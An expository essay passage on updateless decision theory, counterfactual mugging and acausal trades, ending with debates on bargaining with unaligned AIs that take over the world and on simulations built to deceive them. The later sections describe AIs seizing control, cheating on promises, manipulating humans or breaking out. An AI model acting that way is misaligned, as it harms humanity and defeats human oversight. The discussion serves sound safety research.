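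The motivating case is an AI that has to learn what people value. Suppose people want either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI will find out which as soon as it is switched on. A universe full of puplies is worth 90 if they want puppies, and a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they want rainbows. Suppose also that, either way, people care just as much about what the AI would have made in the other case. Making whatever people turn out to want is then worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. Always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, because people who want rainbows value them in both cases. An updateless AI therefore ignores what it learns and makes rainbows even for people who want puppies. The bargain prevents this by guaranteeing the puppy hypothesis at least as much value as it would get from an updating AI.

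The same guarantee would rule out paying in Nesov's game if each parity counts as a separate hypothesis, judged only by the agent's winnings under that parity. An updating agent gets nothing whether the digit is odd or even. Paying would leave the agent $100 worse off under the even hypothesis, and winnings under the odd hypothesis can't make up for that loss. The result changes if a second predictor offers the same game with the parities reversed. Paying in both games then brings the agent $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 under each hypothesis, so it is better off under both. Unlike Nesov's original game, this pair of games leaves the agent richer in the real world.

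The answer changes if the fallback leaves both hypotheses with nothing when they fail to agree. Demski made a rough calculation for this case in 2024, supposing that the agent starts with $500 and that Omega will visit five times. If the agent never pays, the product of its final wealth under the two hypotheses is 500 × 500 = 250,000. If it pays twice, the product is 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000. This is the highest available, so the agent pays twice and then stops.

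The proposal breaks down when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. No acceptable policy then gives both a gain, so the product is zero for every acceptable policy, and the rule scores a policy that benefits all the other hypotheses the same as one that benefits none. Demski acknowledges this flaw and expects that someone can repair it.

### Do updateless agents keep their own design?

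The usual argument against all these compromises is that an agent that isn't fully updateless would want to make itself more so. In 2024 Demski replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents themselves avoid self-modification. *Understanding Trust* sketches proofs that they do, under certain assumptions.

In the simplest result, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same expected payoff. For instance, a robot could pretend to resolder its circuits and then act exactly as the resoldered robot would have acted. An Omega that falsifies only some ways of calculating pi would break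 the fairness assumption.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no self has to trust another. They want a theorem in which the earlier self can't predict what the later one will do, so they use an older version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses each action separately when the time comes.

Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased, though it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green only $2. It presses red, and would be better off rewriting itself to press green. One theorem excludes this by assuming outright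 that the agent never gets stuck with a worse policy, which Demski and colleagues consider unjustifiable. Their main theorem replaces that assumption and the first fairness condition with five others:

1. A self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
2. Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and having that response come about anyway.
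3. The agent knows that it will choose by the updateless rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.
4. The best response to an observation, judged alone, is also part of the best joint plan for that observation and any other.
5. The agent values leaving a choice to its rule at least as highly as it values the best action it could name now.

The fourth assumption excludes the two-button case. Demski and colleagues call the fifth assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to arrange without contradiction.

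In this theorem, an early self trusts a later one without knowing exactly what it will do, which is part of what Garrabrant asked for. But both selves judge by the same prior, and the later self is no better at mathematics. Demski and colleagues call an agent's prior "terrible" when the agent is still working out the consequences of its beliefs. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so it means little that the agent would have made a commitment based on them.

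Another mugging illustrates how a better agent should behave. Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses of the coin. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. The agent should therefore learn from whatever Omega holds fixed, much as *Doubts about Updatelessness* recommends.

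An agent that treated its own calculations this way would suffer less from a bad early prior, because it would act as if it had updated whenever that helped it. Nobody has built one yet. Demski and Soto defined a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say that it isn't very good and that it led to no theorem about self-modification. They conjecture that further conditions on the inductor's beliefs would make such a theorem possible. According to the successor argument, an agent should pay on a computed digit because an agent that refuses would want to replace its own way of deciding. But nobody has proved that an agent that pays while still learning mathematics wouldn't want to replace its way of deciding too.

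## Who is the other party, and can an agent work out what it wants?

An agent needs to know who gains from its policy, however early it chooses that policy. In the mugging and in Wei Dai's problem, the obvious beneficiary could exist only if a digit of pi were different. Several people have looked for a beneficiary in the actual world instead, since that would give the agent an ordinary reason to pay. Their suggestions work for only some versions of the deal.

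### Does the partner have to be impossible?

In Garrabrant's argument for paying, an agent that has calculated an even digit may be Omega's edited copy. If it cares about the real agent's winnings, it should pay whenever it thinks the chance that it is the copy is above 1/101, or about 1%. The argument works whenever Omega predicts by running a convincing copy. It doesn't work if Omega relies on a proof or on the agent's past behaviour, or in Wei Dai's problem, which mentions no copies.

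If the digit position is picked blindly, there are also real winners, since about half of all positions favour the agent. This doesn't help in a single game that was always going to use the 10,000th digit. Some logical coins don't involve a position at all. P versus NP, for example, is a single question and doesn't belong to a large set of similar questions, half of which have the opposite answer.

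The paperclip maximizer can also count on real staples maximizers elsewhere that face the same choice with the roles reversed. One commenter on Wei Dai's problem thought this made the digit irrelevant, since Omega could fly to any planet and make the same offer to any two agents with unrelated goals.

The same commenter noticed that this depends on what the agents want. Suppose one agent values each paperclip at 1 and each staple at −1, and its partner has the opposite values. If both hand over control, the first agent loses 10²⁰ in one universe and gains 10²⁰ in the other. If both keep control, it gains 10¹⁰ in one and loses 10¹⁰ in the other. The total is zero either way, so neither gains by trading. The commenter also wondered about maximizers that want pieces of paper stating the digit's parity, since such goals may not be independent of pi. The commenter had no answer for the case where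 Omega makes its offer only once.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests that the agent may instead be influencing Omega's calculation without helping anyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described the game similarly in 2024. In his view, Omega offers to pay for a decision that doesn't depend on the digit, even if the agent knows it. The agent should ask, without using the digit, whether the payment is worth more than the information. In Nesov's game, the payment averages $4,950, so the agent should accept if ignoring the digit costs it only $50. Soares would refuse if the fact to be ignored were part of how the agent reasons about everything.

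This describes well what the agent controls when Omega actually makes the calculation. But the $4,950 average still includes winnings from the impossible world, and an agent that has found an even digit knows that Omega's calculation will not lead to any payment.

### Minds that nobody runs

Someone who never exists can still have influence through Omega's predictions. Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, uses the term "l-zombie", short for "logical philosophical zombie", for a person who could have existed but doesn't. Some program would, if run, go through all that person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", but nobody ever runs it, so nobody consciously has those thoughts. Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because a large enough universe would contain every possible human brain somewhere, but asks what would follow if there were.

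Most l-zombies would do no harm by concluding that they exist, since nothing depends on what they conclude. Counterfactual mugging is an exception. In Fallenstein's version, Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. Omega then asks a person to choose whether it will create a friendly AI or destroy humanity. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted the person's choice after heads and done the opposite. Someone disposed to choose destruction therefore gives humanity a 99.9% chance of survival, and someone disposed to choose the AI gives it 0.1%.

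If the coin lands tails, the version of the person who hears "heads" is an l-zombie, but Omega's prediction of its choice still determines whether humanity survives. The person can't argue "I am conscious, so the coin must have landed heads", because the l-zombie's program contains the same argument. Fallenstein concludes that the person should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it, since anyone who consciously makes this choice is about to see humanity destroyed.

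In 2010 Fallenstein thought that the only reason to choose destruction was that one would have wanted to commit to it beforehand. Suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. Everyone has always known that the star isn't purple, so nobody ever had a reason to commit. Fallenstein later thought that destruction is probably the right choice even here, because an l-zombie would seem to remember the same ordinary star. If so, Armstrong's agent that never had a chance to commit can't use its existence as an excuse.

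Some readers objected that Omega can't work out what a program would do without in effect running it, which would bring the l-zombie to life. This may be true of a complete prediction, but Omega can make a rough one without running the program. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess what it will do with 10,000. Similarly, Omega could predict people's choices from what they have written about counterfactual mugging. L-zombies therefore extend the argument about copies to a predictor that never runs a copy.

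The argument is harder to extend to a digit of pi. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even would have to accept that it might exist only as part of somebody's prediction, and that the digit might really be odd. The prediction would then have to include a false calculation, which raises the old problem of editing the agent's program.

The idea is more useful for understanding the staples maximizer. Nobody runs the version that controls a universe, but the paperclip maximizer predicts what that version would do and may hand over its own universe because of that prediction. An agent that exists in no possible world can therefore affect how many real staples there are. But its choice never produces a real paperclip, unlike the choice of Fallenstein's l-zombie, which can save real people.

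### Contracts between hypothetical agents

Nesov finds the origin of a single policy for everything mysterious, and has suggested replacing it with many smaller contracts. Hypothetical agents would negotiate these contracts, and each contract would influence only the agents that subscribe to it. An agent would decide what to do by combining the contracts relevant to its situation.

Nesov gives an example with three agents. O knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, E has found that it is even, and U doesn't know. The digit is a 9, so E is impossible, and O has no direct reason to consider what E wants. But U has to take both O and E seriously, and he thinks that O has to take U seriously. O therefore considers E through U, which understands E about as well as it understands O.

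This partly answers the worry that nobody can know anything about an impossible partner. O doesn't have to work out what E would be like in a world with different arithmetic, only what an agent who didn't know the digit of pi would expect of E, and that kind of ignorance is ordinary. The connection between O and U is weaker. If U is O's earlier self, O has much the same reason to consider it as in the successor argument, and anyone who rejected that argument can reject this one. If O has always known the digit, U is hypothetical too, and it is harder to see why O should consider it.

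In a more elaborate version, a contract is a program with its own goals. Agents sign it because they like those goals, without knowing exactly what it will require of them. The contract then chooses a joint policy, which may depend on who has signed. Signing a bad contract is less dangerous than adopting a bad policy for life, because the agent loses only what the contract covers. The agents must still decide how much to find out before they sign.

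### Trades over how hard alignment is

Some proposals apply these ideas to AI, mainly to the question of whether humans can align a superintelligent AI, that is, get it to pursue what they intend.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a deal between branches of a quantum universe. Humans in the branches where they stay in control would eventually simulate newly built AIs that take over the world. They would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that left humans alive and free on Earth. An AI that has really taken over can't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to give up one planet for a chance of ten. Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but kept running copies of their minds.

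These partners are real as long as humans win in some branches, but Soares doubted that humans win in enough branches. People may give humanity a 50% chance because they don't know whether the facts of computer science make alignment easy enough for a civilization like ours. But those facts are the same in every branch, so if they are unfavourable, humans may lose nearly everywhere. Soares calculated that if humans won in fewer than about one branch in 2⁷⁵, the winners could trade away their whole universe without securing a single star for the losers. Matolcsi thought such odds were far too low given the role of chance, and Soares agreed that over 50 years quantum events could change who is born.

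The more the outcome depends on mathematics, the fewer real partners there are. In the extreme case, alignment is so hard that humans lose in every branch. The humans who would have rewarded the AI would then exist only if a false mathematical statement were true. This deal resembles Wei Dai's, with humans and an AI in place of the two maximizers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that civilizations unsure of their competence could agree that the ones that succeed at alignment will rescue the ones that fail. Soares objected that the competent civilizations could discover their advantage by thinking a little further, and would then not want to join, just as nobody wants to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour.

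Greenblatt answered that this was just like a mugging that depends on the 20th digit of pi, which the agent could look up. He imagined civilizations that each give themselves a 50% chance of losing control to AI. By thinking longer, each could learn that its chance is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Before doing this, all of them would want the lucky ones to promise to rescue the unlucky ones. The smoker would also have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking. Soares remained suspicious of an offer that becomes void if anyone thinks about it too hard. He also thought a civilization can't easily ignore its own competence, which, unlike a remote digit of pi, affects all of its reasoning.

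James Faville, another participant, pointed out that the winner who keeps the promise would be an aligned AI rather than the civilization that built it. How this AI thinks need not depend much on how competent its makers were. The AI could learn everything about another civilization's physical history while setting aside the mathematical facts that determine whether such a civilization succeeds at alignment. Faville thought this was much like setting aside a digit of pi. An unaligned AI that did the same would weight the humans' promise by the probability it gave to their success before using those facts, even if humans actually win in a far smaller fraction of branches.

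Suppose the probability that alignment is easy is 15%. An AI that gives up one planet if alignment is hard and receives ten if it is easy gains 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.65 planets on average. If the probability is 5%, it loses 0.45 planets on average, and humans would have to offer more than 19 planets to make the deal worthwhile.

### Insurance against unfavourable mathematics

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post from April 2025, claims that a deal over mathematics has an advantage over a deal between physical branches. A paperclip maximizer that cares about all branches will accept a deal between physical branches only if humans give up more in the branches they win than they receive in the others. Someone who wants as many happy humans as possible across all branches should therefore refuse. Such a person also doesn't need much insurance if humans are certain to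 win in some branch.

Mathematical facts are the same in every branch, so if they make alignment too hard, humans may lose in all of them, and no deal between branches can help. The post calls this logical risk. A deal that depends on how hard alignment is would give humans something if it is hard and the AI something if it is easy.

The table shows how this works in a universe of 1,000 planets, using Matolcsi's ten-for-one price and even odds on whether alignment is easy.

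| | Humans, no deal | Humans, with deal | AI, no deal | AI, with deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Alignment is hard | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Average | 500 | 495.5 | 500 | 504.5 |

The deal improves the worst outcome for both sides, but only the humans accept it to reduce their risk. They lose 4.5 planets on average, which makes sense if they care more about keeping Earth than about having 1,000 planets instead of 990. An AI that values every planet equally is indifferent to risk, so it accepts only because it gains 4.5 planets on average.

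These averages matter to an agent that doesn't yet know how hard alignment is, or that sticks to the policy it would have chosen before it knew. Humans who have won know that they no longer need rescuing. Wei Dai doubted that people today can bind them, and compared them to an adult who would ignore a childhood promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep the promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Wei Dai replied that even such a small share would matter much more to people who could turn all their resources into what they ultimately value.

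### Simulations that hide the true mathematics

The post on Karma Tests also proposes a way for a real party to act as the impossible partner. A powerful civilization can't make 2 + 2 equal 5 in a simulation, but it can edit the minds inside so that they never think about certain parts of mathematics. It can give them false mathematics instead, and adjust what they observe so that predictions based on it seem to come true. The post calls this a logical counterfactual simulation.

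The simulators would change what the post calls "Kingmaker Logic", the part of mathematics and logic that determines which agents end up in charge. In one simulation, it might seem provable that alignment is very hard and that unaligned AIs therefore rule. In another, elderly women might rule by magic. Whenever they tried to work out how their universe works, the simulators would edit their thoughts so that magic seemed mathematically inevitable. If someone noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could rewind the simulation and prevent the discovery.

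Each simulation tests how its rulers treat weaker agents. The simulators reveal themselves afterwards and give kind rulers resources in the real world. They give harsh rulers less but don't punish them severely, because the simulators might be in a test themselves. To avoid causing real suffering, the simulators would replace the rulers' victims with actors.

The simulators could exist in a possible world that the AI wrongly believes is impossible. Suppose alignment is easy, and humans who have succeeded at it simulate an AI that seems to have proved it impossible. The AI believes that no humans could have succeeded, but its simulators did, and they can reward it. If alignment really is impossible, no such simulators exist, and an AI that trusts its proof has no reason to expect a reward. The proposal therefore works only on an AI that doubts its proof, just as an agent must doubt its calculation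 of pi before it can suspect that it is Omega's edited copy.

A commenter thought the tests would give a superintelligence little evidence about how common such tests are elsewhere, because humans would be running them to influence AIs and a civilization with no alignment problem would have no reason to run them. The commenter also doubted that anyone could understand a superintelligence well enough to deceive every part of its mind.

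The post's author replied that a remote possibility would be enough. Any civilization in which one side of a conflict fears losing completely might have a motive to run such tests, and the minds being tested could be much less capable than the simulators. An AI might then use a billionth of its universe to be kind. If it could reach 10²² stars, weaker agents would get ten trillion of them. This would be worthwhile for the AI if it had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward as large as its whole universe.

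This calculation includes only simulators who reward kindness. Soares has asked why simulators wouldn't instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. A one-in-a-billion chance of a reward for kindness gives an AI no reason to be kind if an equally likely simulator would give the same reward for the opposite behaviour. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect simulators to reward kindness more often than its opposite.

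### What would someone in that world want?

Even in a deal between physical branches, the humans who win have to know what to give the AIs in return. Some AIs may want paperclips, others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggested that the winners spin a quantum wheel to choose which kind of AI to benefit. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally common kinds, each takes over in one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the branches that humans lose, and the wheel selects it in the same share of the branches that humans win. So relative to how common it is, each kind benefits as often as it would if it were the only kind.

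Soares at first thought that an AI could tell it was probably real, because simulators would have to spread their guesses over far too many imaginary AIs. He changed his mind while negotiating a bet. He accepted that simulators could base a simulation on a real civilization that was about to build a dangerous AI, and that convincing simulations could support the trade even if the simulators were guessing about many details.

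A quantum wheel can't select a being from a logically impossible world, because no physical branch contains such a being. In the discussion of *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, Matolcsi said he had no idea how to please beings with power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. An AI that wants to be kind to weaker agents would first have to decide what counts as an agent. Its simulators might be people made of crystal who mainly want others to stop breaking rocks. The simulators might also want the AI to create new agents, not just look after existing ones.

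The post's author answered that the universe is big enough for the AI to look after every kind of weaker agent, including humans, octopuses and insects. This would protect humans even if the AI had no idea which agents the simulators cared about. Matolcsi replied that there is enough room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that might count as an agent under a looser definition, or for everyone who doesn't yet exist.

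An AI could also favour simple goals. "Be kind to existing agents" is short, so it might come early in the AI's list of guesses. Ordinary mathematics gives this preference some support, because there are infinitely many possible instructions and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so sufficiently long instructions must on the whole receive very little. But Matolcsi pointed out that beings with different mathematics might give longer statements more weight and still find that everything adds up to 1. An argument for simplicity that relies on the true rules of addition therefore doesn't show what they would prefer.

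Evolution may not help an agent work out what the other party wants either. The author thought that few agents would want others to suffer, because evolution tends to produce similar kinds of minds. Matolcsi answered that beings in an impossible world need not have evolved, and that nobody knows how to work out which of them are common. He agreed that trades across different mathematics were worth trying eventually, but thought there was a decent chance that they basically wouldn't work.

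The author had already conceded that some impossible worlds are out of reach, because any procedure for imagining a world where 2 + 2 = 5 has to do arithmetic that relies on 2 + 2 = 4. He then suggested a narrower deal in which the simulators change only how likely the AI is to succeed in taking over, and reward it directly for sparing humans. Matolcsi thought this might work, though he wasn't sure one could still speak of "humans" in a world with different logic.

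The narrower deal seems much more promising. The AI can study actual humans and ask what similar humans would want if alignment had been easier. Wei Dai's paperclip maximizer has a similar advantage, since Omega tells it that the other party wants staples. In both cases, the agent knows what its partner wants because the impossible world differs from the real one in a single fact. The agent at least has a recognisable partner to start from, though nobody can say in general how much else would have to change with that fact.

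### Starting with nearby branches

Matolcsi recommends leaving trades with impossible partners until last. An AI would begin with a small group of possible partners who would all recognise the group as a natural place to start. His example is the winners of the AI race, both humans and unaligned AIs, in the quantum branches that have split since the release of ChatGPT. Once they had agreed on terms, they could bargain together with winners from branches that split earlier, then with agents in other kinds of physical world, and finally with agents in worlds with different mathematics. He credits much of this idea to a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo. A deal among all the agents that might have existed would skip these steps and begin with the partners hardest to understand.

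Nearby partners are much easier to understand, but they provide little protection against logical risk. They live under the same mathematics as we do, and their civilizations are much like ours, so if alignment is too hard here, it is probably too hard there as well. Partners that would have won under different mathematics could provide that protection, but an AI can't easily work out what they want.

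Soares considered how much a wider pool of civilizations could offer. Suppose one civilization in a thousand survives, each survivor devotes a millionth of its resources to rescuing others, and distance and competing offers reduce the value of this contribution by another factor of a thousand. The losers would still get a trillionth of the universe, or ten billion of its 10²² stars. But he thought there was a decent chance that failures are so strongly correlated that even this wider pool would contain too few survivors.

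Soares also has more general doubts about bargaining with a superior AI. In his view, an AI with a good decision theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If humans hope to release an AI in exchange for a share of the universe, their decision has to depend on whether it will keep its promise. An AI that intends to cheat can give them the same arguments as an honest one, and may be able to manipulate them or break out anyway. Soares suspects that people who understood the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it was honest could build an aligned AI instead.

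Matolcsi's proposal avoids this problem, since humans reward the AIs only after winning and can see how the simulated AIs behaved. It still has to compete with other offers for the AI's resources. Soares thinks distant trades probably contribute very little compared with the simpler possibility that the AI keeps scans of human brains and later sells them to kind aliens it meets in this universe.
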